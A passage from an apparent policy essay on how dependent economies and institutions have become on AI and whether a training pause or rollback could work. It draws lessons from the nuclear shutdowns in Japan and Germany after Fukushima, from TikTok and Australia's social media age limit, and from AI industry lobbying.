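This result looks less dramatic in Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared more than 36,000 GitHub users by experience. Without ChatGPT, less experienced developers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced developers became less productive at routine tasks. The average effect of losing the tool therefore depends on who was using it and for what.

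The ban also came only four months after ChatGPT's launch, when few firms could have dismissed staff or redesigned their work around it. Other AI tools remained available, and many people probably used a virtual private network to reach ChatGPT. The quick recovery is therefore good evidence that a partial ban on a new product causes little lasting disruption, but weak evidence about a complete rollback today. If people did recover by evading the ban, a similar recovery after a government withdrew a dangerous model wouldn't show that the withdrawal had worked.

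Service failures provide another natural experiment. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) compared stock trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. Trading volume fell during the outages, especially for companies that had just released news, which suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret it. But outages usually last hours, and investors can often wait that long. The study shows that investors use AI for this work, but it doesn't show that they have lost the ability to do it themselves.

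The US government attempted a more deliberate withdrawal in February 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. A department memo, reported by CBS News in March, set a 180-day limit and allowed exemptions for critical missions with no workable alternative. Anthropic sued, and later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate decision labeling the company a supply-chain risk.

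The terms of the order suggest that the department had come to rely on Anthropic's models for some of its work within a few years of the first deployments. It expected to need months to replace them, even though it could use another company's AI, but some of that time would have gone to security approvals and new contracts, which the government could speed up in an emergency. The case is therefore better evidence of the difficulty of changing suppliers than of working without AI.

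### Evidence that people lose skills

The colonoscopy study mentioned earlier offers the most direct evidence that fallback capacity can decline while the staff stay the same. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four centers in Poland that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight suspicious growths. It compared procedures that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they performed without it in the three months after.

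| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The drop of 6 percentage points means doctors found growths in about a fifth fewer patients. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the decline wasn't due to beginners failing to learn.

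The study can't establish that AI caused the decline. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first in ways that couldn't be corrected for. The doctors may also have been busier or less attentive for other reasons. The study also didn't follow the doctors long enough to show whether their performance would recover after a few weeks without AI. If it did, a hospital could restore much of its fallback capacity by having doctors regularly work without AI, but otherwise a rollback would harm patients even in hospitals that had kept every doctor.

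### Where dependence is deep and where it is shallow

Chipmakers, the countries that manufacture their equipment, and the lenders who finance data centers depend most on AI investment. For the United States as a whole, the evidence suggests that a training pause would slow growth, and would cause a mild recession if share prices collapsed. Either outcome would be serious, but much less severe than the halt to the entire economy that Sacks described.

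Dependence on AI use is concentrated too. TS Lombard estimates that about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from 1 percent of their customers, many of them young AI companies that are still losing money. These young companies have built their products on the models and might not survive a rollback. Software firms are probably the next most dependent, since they adopted AI early and use it for their main work.

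Most other businesses could probably still manage without AI, though with some disruption. Slok argues in Lichtenberg (2026), *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, that mainstream companies don't need the latest model and won't pay for it. If he is right, a training pause would cost them very little. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, expects AI investment to pay off eventually through higher productivity, which would make a pause or a rollback more expensive than it would be today.

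National averages may hide heavy dependence in a few critical places. A bank's fraud checks or a hospital's security team could rely on AI while the rest of the organization barely uses it. The Defense Department's exemptions suggest that such cases already exist.

Dependence also seems to be growing, and hiring may be an earlier sign of it than layoffs. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI affects young workers mainly by leading firms to hire fewer of them. Hatzius reports that industries where more firms use AI now tend to have weaker employment growth, though this correlation doesn't prove that AI is the cause. A hospital that has stopped hiring clerks could still withdraw its AI and rely on its older clerks, but only until they retire.

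## How Japan and Germany shut down nuclear reactors after Fukushima

Japan and Germany have both shut down nuclear reactors that their economies relied on. In early 2011, reactors supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity and about a quarter of Germany's. On March 11, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Within five months Germany had permanently closed eight of its 17 reactors, and within fourteen months Japan had none running. Both countries withdrew reactors already in service, so these were rollbacks, the most disruptive kind of halt. The shutdowns disprove the strongest form of the entrenchment argument, that nobody can stop a technology once it is part of a country's infrastructure. They don't show whether stopping was wise or whether anyone could do the same with AI.

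### Japan's reactors stopped one at a time

Japan's 54 reactors closed gradually rather than under a single order. Japanese law already required each reactor to stop for inspection at least every 13 months, and after the accident the utilities couldn't get approval to restart them. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, one of the world's largest nuclear plants, unit 7 stopped in August 2011, unit 5 in January 2012 and unit 6 that March, according to a reactor list from the industry body JAIF (2026). The last reactor in the country, at Tomari, stopped on May 5, 2012.

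Several bodies shared authority over the reactors. The national government required new safety tests before any restart. By long custom, utilities also sought the local governor's consent, although no law gave governors a veto. In May 2011, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Chubu Electric to close its Hamaoka plant because of the earthquake risk there. He had no power to order the closure, but the company complied within days. A new Nuclear Regulation Authority took over in 2012 and could require old reactors to meet new standards. Courts could also intervene, and in 2016 one ordered a running reactor at Takahama to shut down.

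Because the reactors had to stop anyway, in most cases officials did not need to switch off a working plant. They only had to withhold permission to restart it, which is politically easier. AI models have no comparable routine stop. A hospital's model keeps running until somebody decides to withdraw it, and that person takes the blame for the disruption.

Japanese utilities replaced the lost nuclear power mainly by burning more imported gas, oil and coal. They ran their thermal plants harder and restarted mothballed ones, and imports of liquefied natural gas rose by about a quarter within two years. The trade ministry estimated that the extra fuel cost ¥3.6 trillion (about $36 billion) in fiscal 2013. People also used less electricity. In the summer of 2011 the government ordered large customers around Tokyo and in the northeast to cut their peak demand by 15 percent, partly because the tsunami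 had also damaged thermal plants. Offices dimmed their lights, and some factories moved shifts to the weekend.

Japan first restarted reactors in the region that depended on them most. Kansai Electric, which supplies Osaka, had relied on reactors for nearly half of its electricity. Fearing summer shortages, the government let it restart two reactors at Ohi in July 2012, only two months after the country's last running reactor had stopped. Both went offline again in September 2013, and Japan then ran without nuclear power for almost two years.

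### Germany returned to an old plan

Germany had planned to give up nuclear power long before Fukushima. The anti-nuclear movement began in the 1970s and helped create the Green Party. In 2000, a government that included the Greens agreed with the utilities to close every reactor by the early 2020s, but Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. After Fukushima, an estimated 250,000 people protested in the streets. Merkel suspended the extension within days of the accident and took eight reactors, mostly the oldest, offline for testing.

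None of the eight reactors restarted. That summer parliament passed a law that set a closing date for every reactor. Utilities closed three more between 2015 and 2019, and another three at the end of 2021. The last three were due to close in December 2022, but Russia had cut gas supplies to Germany after invading Ukraine, so parliament let them run through the winter. They closed on April 15, 2023. Dependence delayed the end of the phase-out by three and a half months but didn't prevent it.

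German courts later ruled that the March 2011 order closing the Biblis plant was unlawful, partly because officials hadn't given its owner a proper hearing. In 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld most of the phase-out law but found that the utilities were entitled to some compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies €2.43 billion.

Those companies might have fought the closures harder if they had owned only reactors. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates that the closures cut yearly operating profits from nuclear power by $1.6 billion. But the companies also owned many coal and gas plants, which earned more because electricity prices rose. A tax on nuclear fuel would also have taken much of what they would have gained by keeping the reactors open.

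### What the shutdowns cost

The economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha compared what happened in Germany with what would probably have happened if the reactors had kept running. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of demand, weather, fuel prices and the output of individual power plants from 2010 to 2017, then used it to predict how much each plant would have produced with and without the phase-out.

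Researchers found that Germany lost 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of this, and most of the rest came from imports and gas. Wholesale electricity prices rose by 3.9 percent. The table shows what the phase-out cost Germany each year.

| Effect | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
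| Damage to the climate | 1.8 |
| More expensive electricity generation | 1.6 |
| Lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Total (parts don't add up exactly because of rounding) | 12.2 |

The largest cost comes from about 1,100 additional deaths a year, each valued at $7.9 million. If each death is valued at $3 million instead, the total falls to $6.4 billion. If the phase-out led Germany to build more wind and solar power than it otherwise would have, the total is $10.4 billion. A second method, based on readings from pollution monitors near the plants, puts the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion, about half the main estimate. The revised paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), gives a total of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The estimates vary, but the costs are well above the benefits in all of them.

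The economists also calculated how likely an accident would have to be for the phase-out to pay off. They assumed that the reactors would otherwise have closed gradually by 2032. Over those 21 years the phase-out would cost about $250 billion, while a disaster like Fukushima might cost $750 billion. The break-even probability is therefore

*250 / 750 = 33 percent*

One estimate they cite gives even odds of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors, so even the 60-year figure implies a chance of only about 1 percent there over the 21 years. If the phase-out cost €3 billion a year, that chance would still have to be roughly 10 percent for the policy to break even. An accident in a more densely populated part of Germany could do more damage than Fukushima did, but the damage would have to be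 many times greater to change the result.

Other estimates of the deaths differ widely:

| Estimate | Additional deaths | Additional CO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and colleagues' 2020 paper | 1,100 a year | 36 million tons a year |
| A preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* | 5,800 in total | 230 million tons in total |
| The pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet | 24,000 in total | 950 million tons in total |

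WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) counts emissions up to March 2026. Its figures for deaths and emissions are both four times the preprint's. All three estimates imply 25 to 30 deaths per million tons of CO₂. The dispute is therefore more about how much coal and gas the reactors would have displaced than about how deadly coal is.

Defenders of the phase-out argue that it wasn't a sudden reaction to Fukushima. RenewEconomy's *Why Germany’s decision to phase out nuclear power is smart economics* points out that the final closing date matched the one Germany had chosen in 2000. On this view, the 2011 decision mostly canceled a recent extension, and several of the oldest reactors would have closed within a few years anyway. That shifts blame from the 2011 decision to the one made in 2000, but the pollution from coal is just as harmful either way.

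*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) studied the effect of higher electricity prices in Japan. Prices rose by as much as 38 percent, with larger increases in regions whose utilities had relied more on reactors. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died during very cold weather, probably because they heated their homes less. The paper estimated about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities that held 28 percent of the population. If the rest of the country was affected equally, the national total would be about 4,600.

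They originally concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident, for which they used a figure of 1,232 deaths, mostly linked to the evacuation. A later version of their abstract omits this comparison. The result depends on which deaths are counted. Fukushima Prefecture's tally of disaster-related deaths exceeds 2,300, but it includes people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami. To judge the decision, the shutdown's deaths should be compared with those from future accidents it might have prevented, since closing reactors couldn't save anyone from an accident that had already happened. Because the shutdown's harm came through heating bills, the government could have avoided some of it by subsidizing electricity for poor and elderly people in winter.

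There is good evidence that the shutdowns did more harm than good in both countries. Yet 81 percent of German residents supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. In *Out of phase*, Deschenes, one of the economists behind the German estimates, suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, while nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. The German government didn't correct this impression. According to the Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, the government didn't assess the costs and benefits before deciding.

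This complicates the entrenchment argument, which depends on officials giving more weight to the visible costs of a halt than to uncertain future harm. After Fukushima, the future harm was easier to see than the costs of a halt. Officials may be biased toward whichever harm is more visible, and for AI, which one is more visible depends on the kind of halt. A rollback that closed a hospital's admissions desk would be reported the same day. The costs of a training pause, such as a medicine that nobody discovers, would be as hard to see as deaths from coal smoke. On this evidence, a training pause would be politically much easier than a rollback, and officials might even order a pause that did more harm than good.

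### Japan's restarts

Japan has reversed its halt only partly and with difficulty. Of the original 54 reactors, utilities have restarted 15 and permanently closed 21, and the other 18 are still idle. According to Power Technology's *Japan’s nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026), Japan's reactors produced 101 terawatt-hours in 2025. That is about a third of their output before the accident.

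Japan's government has wanted more restarts for most of this time, and its reasons have grown stronger. It expects AI data centers to increase electricity demand (*Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026*, 2026). Imported fuel has also become more expensive. The American Nuclear Society's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026) quotes an opposition leader who wanted full use of nuclear power because the conflict in Iran had raised energy bills. In July 2026 the government set a target of replacing up to five old reactors by the 2040s and up to 14 by the 2050s.

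Even so, a restart can take more than a decade. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which also owned Fukushima Daiichi, applied to restart the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 reactor in September 2013. The regulator approved the reactor's safety design in 2017 but later barred TEPCO from operating the plant for more than two years because of security failures. TEPCO then needed Niigata Prefecture's consent. The reactor entered commercial operation in April 2026, fourteen years after it had stopped.

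Other reactors have run into different obstacles:

- **Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7** will restart more than a year later than planned, because TEPCO is behind schedule on a required anti-terrorism facility, Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) reported in November.
- **Tokai 2** needs safety work that will now last until February 2029 instead of December 2026. Its owner had to redesign part of the sea wall after finding defects in the foundations, according to 日本時事新聞's *東海第二原発の安全対策工事、終了を2029年2月に延期 防潮堤の設計変更で2年2か月遅れ* (2026).
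- **Hamaoka 3 and 4** have no prospect of an early restart. Chubu Electric withdrew its application in September 2026 after admitting that it had falsified earthquake data.
- **Tsuruga 2** failed its review because of an active fault under the site, World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan* records.

Japan's halt has lasted because a reactor stays off until several independent bodies agree to turn it on. A similar rule might keep an AI pause in place even after governments lost their enthusiasm, which could encourage the pause's supporters. Japan's experience also gives some support to people who fear that a pause would last much longer than intended. Katja Grace replied to them that nobody would forget a technology as useful as AI, but most of Japan's reactors are still off or gone even though Japan never forgot nuclear power. The long halt has also made it harder to return to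 nuclear power, and the government now has to encourage companies to invest in the industry and train skilled workers again, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

Once a reactor is running again, however, the pressure to keep it running returns. In 2020 a reactor at Sendai had to stop because its owner missed the deadline for an anti-terrorism facility. The Thai news site RYT9 reported that in August 2026 the regulator said it would change how it calculates that deadline, so that Onagawa 2 wouldn't have to stop in December for the same reason. Work promised in exchange for a restart can also fall behind schedule. Niigata had asked for better evacuation routes before it consented, but by November 2026 workers hadn't finished any of the 88 planned road projects, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし*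 (2026).

### The conditions that made a halt possible

Five conditions helped Japan and Germany shut down their reactors: a visible disaster, a substitute for nuclear power, spare capacity, a small number of sites, and legal authority. Some of these conditions also hold for a pause in AI training, but few hold for a rollback.

Everyone could see the explosions at Fukushima and knew what had caused them. AI has caused security incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach, but no disaster on that scale. If it takes such a disaster to halt AI development, the halt will come too late for its victims, as it did in Japan. An AI disaster might also be much harder to contain than a meltdown. Germany's example is more hopeful, because its government acted in response to an accident in another country.

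Finding a substitute for nuclear power was easy because electricity from coal is the same as electricity from uranium. Customers didn't have to change their appliances or learn anything new. The nearest equivalent for AI is an older model or a competitor's model, but it would work as a substitute only if it could do the job and lacked the dangerous ability that prompted the shutdown. A pause on training new models would need no substitute because existing models would stay in use.

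Power companies keep spare plants to meet peak demand, and this spare capacity also helped Germany and Japan shut down reactors after Fukushima. The eight reactors that Germany closed in 2011 made up only about 5 percent of its generating capacity, and Japan had idle thermal plants. Organizations have no similar everyday reason to employ spare clerks in case AI fails, although most could still manage without AI today.

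Japan's 54 reactors stood on 17 sites, and four companies owned Germany's reactors. Inspectors could check that each reactor was off, and nobody could copy one and run it elsewhere. Training frontier models is almost as concentrated, but inference isn't, since people can copy a trained model and run it almost anywhere.

Governments already had legal authority over reactors because utilities needed a license to run them, while hardly any AI system needs a license to stay in service. Germany's court defeats also suggest that a government can halt operations before settling the legal questions, if it is willing to pay compensation.

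Japan and Germany could also shut down reactors without helping a rival overtake them, an advantage that AI developers lack. Germany could buy electricity from neighbors whose reactors were still running. A country that gave up AI while others continued might fall behind them economically and militarily, and it couldn't make up the loss by importing coal, as a country can when it closes reactors.

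## How social media's harms were recognized after billions had joined

Fukushima showed the danger of nuclear power in a few days, but no single disaster has done the same for social media. Its suspected harms, such as depression and poor body image among teenagers, develop slowly and have many other possible causes. Strong public warnings came only after billions of people had joined, the same order the entrenchment argument predicts for AI. But governments may instead have acted slowly because the evidence of harm was weak, which gave them reason to hesitate.

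| Date | Facebook's monthly users | Evidence of harm, or response to it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2006 | About 12 million | None yet; Facebook had just opened to anyone aged 13 or over |
| 2013 | About 1.2 billion | A small study found that young adults felt worse after using Facebook |
| 2017 | 2 billion | Psychologists linked a rise in teenage depression to phones and social media |
| September 2021 | 2.9 billion | The Wall Street Journal published Facebook's internal research on teenagers |
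| May 2023 | 3 billion | The US Surgeon General issued an advisory on young people's mental health |
| 2026 | More than 3 billion | A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young user |

The 2013 study followed only 82 people for two weeks. Better evidence came from Facebook's opening to one American college after another between 2004 and 2006, which let researchers compare students who had it with students who didn't yet. In 2022, the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin published such a comparison, based on old health surveys, and found that Facebook's arrival had worsened students' mental health. This evidence came late partly because nobody had looked for it earlier. Somebody with the same surveys might have found the effect by about 2008, when Facebook had around 100 million users.

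In a 2019 presentation, Facebook staff wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The public did not see this research until two years later, after the former employee Frances Haugen leaked it. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who struggled with them more often said that Instagram helped than that it hurt.

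A Los Angeles jury decided that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict. Both companies have appealed. The verdict concerns one woman who said she became addicted as a child, so it is weak evidence of how social media affects teenagers in general.

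### How large the harm to teenagers is

In his 2023 advisory, Surgeon General Vivek Murthy wrote that nobody could yet conclude that social media was safe enough for children. He cited research in which teenagers who used it for more than three hours a day had twice the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety. But this link may exist because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. Later that year, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research didn't show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. In 2019, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski had calculated that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in teenagers' well-being.

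More recent work hasn't settled the dispute. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that even reviews of reviews have found only small associations between social media use and mental health. Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026), in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, argue that hours of use are the wrong thing to measure, because the risk depends more on how vulnerable a teenager is, what content the platform promotes and whether use has become compulsive.

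A small average effect could hide severe harm to a minority. Researchers measure such effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ. If social media worsened the mental health of one teenager in 20 by a full standard deviation and left the others unaffected, the average effect would be 0.05 standard deviations, which most researchers would call very small. Comparing users with non-users also misses any harm that both groups suffer. A girl who stays off Instagram may be lonely because all her friends are on it, and her loneliness would make Instagram's users look healthier by comparison.

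Doubt about the harm explains slow action until 2021 at least as well as dependence does. Doubt explains less after that, because many legislators were convinced of the harm. In July 2024 the US Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but the House didn't vote on it before the session ended. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, and civil liberties groups feared that it would lead to censorship. Users' attachment to the platforms played little visible part in the bill's failure.

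### What people ask to be paid to leave

Economists have measured that attachment by offering people money to stop using Facebook. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked Facebook users for the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median was about $100 and the mean about $180. The researchers then randomly selected some of the users who would accept $102 and paid them to deactivate before the 2018 midterm elections.

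Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People watched more television alone and spent more time with friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarized political views, and reported slightly better well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Some weeks after the experiment, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group. They also asked for up to 14 percent less money to give it up again.

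People therefore seem to overestimate how much they will miss a service, and opposition to withdrawing it may be strongest beforehand. But the experiment left out everyone who had asked for more than $102 to spend four weeks without Facebook. Those were the most attached users, and they might have found it much harder.

### Users who would rather the platform didn't exist

The amount people would have to be paid to quit alone can also mislead because each new user may make life worse for those who stay out. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility on more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. This would add to the effect in Arthur's model of lock-in, in which each new user makes a technology more valuable to the others.

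The researchers asked students to put a price on three ways of leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. In the first, the student would leave alone. In the second, the student would leave after the researchers had asked all the other participants at their university to leave too. In the third, the student could choose whether all participants, including themselves, would leave together. The researchers said they would carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the university's students.

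| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted for leaving when the others had been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount students would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The first and third rows look contradictory, but they compare TikTok with different things. Somebody who leaves alone swaps a world in which everyone uses TikTok for one in which everyone else does. The price of leaving alone is therefore

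*value of using TikTok − value of being left out*

Taken at face value, the averages imply that, compared with a world without TikTok, using it is worth −$24 to a student and being the only student not on it is worth −$79. Leaving alone therefore costs the student −24 − (−79) = $55. This means a student can wish TikTok didn't exist and still sensibly refuse to quit. When the researchers asked such students why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

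Individual demand can therefore greatly overstate what a society would lose by removing a product. For 1,000 of these students, adding up what each would need to be paid to quit TikTok while others stayed suggests that a ban would cost them $55,000, but asking them directly about a ban suggests that they would gain $24,000.

To check whether students just disliked technology, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps. Students valued these less when everyone would lose them, but they still wanted a large payment to give them up. Whether a product is a trap therefore depends on the product. The result is also limited by its sample. Only 57 percent of the people who started the TikTok survey, and 46 percent of those who started the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who refuse to consider leaving are probably more attached to the apps.

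If the result holds more widely, a law that removes a platform for everyone should meet less resistance than users' behavior suggests. Two governments have since tried something similar.

### The law against TikTok

In April 2024 the United States passed a law giving TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until January 19, 2025, to sell the app's American business. If ByteDance didn't sell, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop serving the app. Legislators mainly feared that the Chinese government could collect Americans' data or influence what they watched, and teenagers' mental health was a lesser concern.

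About 170 million Americans used TikTok, but their attachment to it didn't stop Congress from passing a law in 2024 that required its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or face a ban. In March of that year, TikTok prompted users to call their representatives, and they flooded congressional offices with calls. A House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025.

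TikTok went offline the next night for only about half a day. Donald Trump, who was about to take office, promised to delay enforcement, and as president he did so repeatedly for a year. The law allowed a single extension of 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred control of the American business to a joint venture led by Oracle and two investment firms. ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 percent, and users kept access to the app.

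*The Law of Stop* found that when nobody halts a harmful system, it is usually because nobody has the legal authority to do so. Here Congress had granted the authority and the courts had upheld it, but President Trump still didn't use it. His motives are hard to separate. He credited TikTok with winning him young voters, a major Republican donor held a large stake in ByteDance, and the app was useful in trade talks with China. The government had also published little evidence that China had misused TikTok, and public support for a ban had fallen from 50 percent in early 2023 to about a third, according to Pew Research Center surveys. Users' attachment to the app probably mattered through politics, since no president wants to shut down an app that half the country uses.

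Popularity alone doesn't protect an app from being banned. India banned TikTok in June 2020, days after a deadly clash on its border with China, although about 200 million Indians used the app. Instagram and YouTube soon offered similar short videos. As with nuclear power, a substitute and a sense of emergency made withdrawal much easier.

### Australia's age limit

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. An editorial, *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), cites a government-commissioned study which found that 96 percent of Australians aged 10 to 15 already used social media. The head of eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, described the task as "unwinding 20 years of entrenched social media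 practices" in the regulator's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*.

The first numbers looked impressive. Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts within days, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026). But one child can have several accounts, and surveys of children show a much smaller change:

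| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who agree that most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who agree that kids without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had recently used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

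The second row comes from Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) and the others from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), which compares surveys from just before the ban and about three months after it. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) reported that other research by the regulator found a larger fall in account holding, from 49.7 to 31.3 percent. In the three-month survey, most children noticed little or no change in their well-being, and 65.4 percent said the restrictions hadn't affected them.

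Independent researchers found similarly weak effects. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and three months after. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reported that more than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. The radio station Central FM reported that daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds but didn't change among those aged 12 and 13. The ban doesn't seem to have become more effective with time. In a July 2026 survey of 136 teenagers, 105 had kept or created an account since the ban, and they used social media about as much each day as a similar group had in 2024, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026).

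The platforms had barely tried to remove children, which explains these results more than the children's attachment does. About half of those who still had an account told eSafety that the platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age, and 18 percent said it had guessed their age wrongly. Some did evade the ban, and 37 percent had listed their age as 16 or over, but few needed elaborate tricks. Stricter checks would show how hard children would try to stay.

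The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube aren't fully complying with child account ban* reported that Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, accuses the companies of doing the "absolute bare minimum because they want these laws to fail". Meta says it has removed more than 1.5 million accounts and is still improving its checks, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

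The law has slowed enforcement too. To win a fine, the regulator must prove that a platform lacked appropriate systems, and showing that children still have accounts isn't enough. MLex (2026) reported that the regulator hadn't started any such case by August 2026. In October Wells said she expected legal action against five platforms, as The News International (2026) reported in *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban*. Reddit and a rights group have asked Australia's highest court to strike the law down (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

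Weak enforcement also makes the ban a poor test of the idea of a collective trap. A ban frees children from the fear of missing out only if their friends leave too, and most friends stayed. The falls in the third and fourth rows of the table suggest that the pressure to join has eased a little. About two-thirds of parents supported the policy both before and after it began.

### How far this applies to AI

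The comparison with social media is imperfect because firms use AI to produce goods and services. A teenager who loses Instagram loses entertainment and contact with friends, while a hospital that loses its AI model may be unable to admit patients on time. Some businesses depend on social media for advertising and sales, but few would have to stop their main work without it.

The collective trap probably applies to only some business uses of AI. An investment firm might pay for a faster trading model only because its rivals have one, and all of them might be better off if none did. Adding up what such firms pay for AI would overstate the cost of withdrawing it, just as adding up the prices users put on leaving TikTok did. But a hospital that uses AI to check prescriptions gains whether or not other hospitals do the same, so withdrawing it would cause a real loss, as withdrawing a map app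 would.

AI developers may be in a similar trap. Each would fall behind if it stopped alone, yet the four biggest labs have endorsed a slower pace for the industry. Their spending on the next model is so poor evidence that they would object to a pause that applied to everyone. Unlike the students in the experiment, though, the labs would need a pause that included rivals in China, and no single government can bind all of these developers.

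Large organizations should be less likely than teenagers to evade a ban. Hospitals, for example, keep records, sign contracts and answer to inspectors, so they are unlikely to open accounts under false names. Individuals with a downloaded copy of a model could evade a ban more easily, as 14-year-olds in Australia have. In either case, a government that relied on AI companies to carry out a rollback would be asking them to remove their own customers, as Australia asked the platforms to do.

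None of these cases resembles a training pause. The closest equivalent would have been a ban on new features, such as more absorbing ways to recommend videos, that left existing accounts alone. Users would have had little reason to protest, but the companies would still have had reason to fight the ban.

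## AI industry money and the politics of a slowdown

A training pause could have almost no effect on users and still fail if the companies it hurt persuaded officials to block it. Wealthy industries employ lobbyists who meet legislators all year and often know more about the technology than the legislators do. In 2024 Meta spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying, while OpenAI, still new to Washington, spent less than $2 million. Campaign money helps friendly candidates and can deter others from opposing the industry. Data centers also pay local taxes and employ builders, which gives local politicians a reason to defend them. The taxes matter more in the long run because a finished data center needs few staff.

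Officials may also protect the industry without pressure from it, because they fear falling share prices or a Chinese lead in AI. An exaggerated estimate of economic dependence can then deter them from a pause as much as an accurate one. An official who believed Sacks's claim that stopping AI progress would halt the US economy might refuse a pause that would only have slowed growth.

An industry with enough money can lobby and fund campaigns even if society does not depend on its products. Tobacco companies held off regulation for decades, although no hospital or bank needed cigarettes to operate. Heavy political spending by AI companies is therefore poor evidence that society relies on AI, although Barnett argues that company influence and dependence reinforce each other.

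### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies couldn't cope with fifty sets of rules. State officials from both parties objected, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

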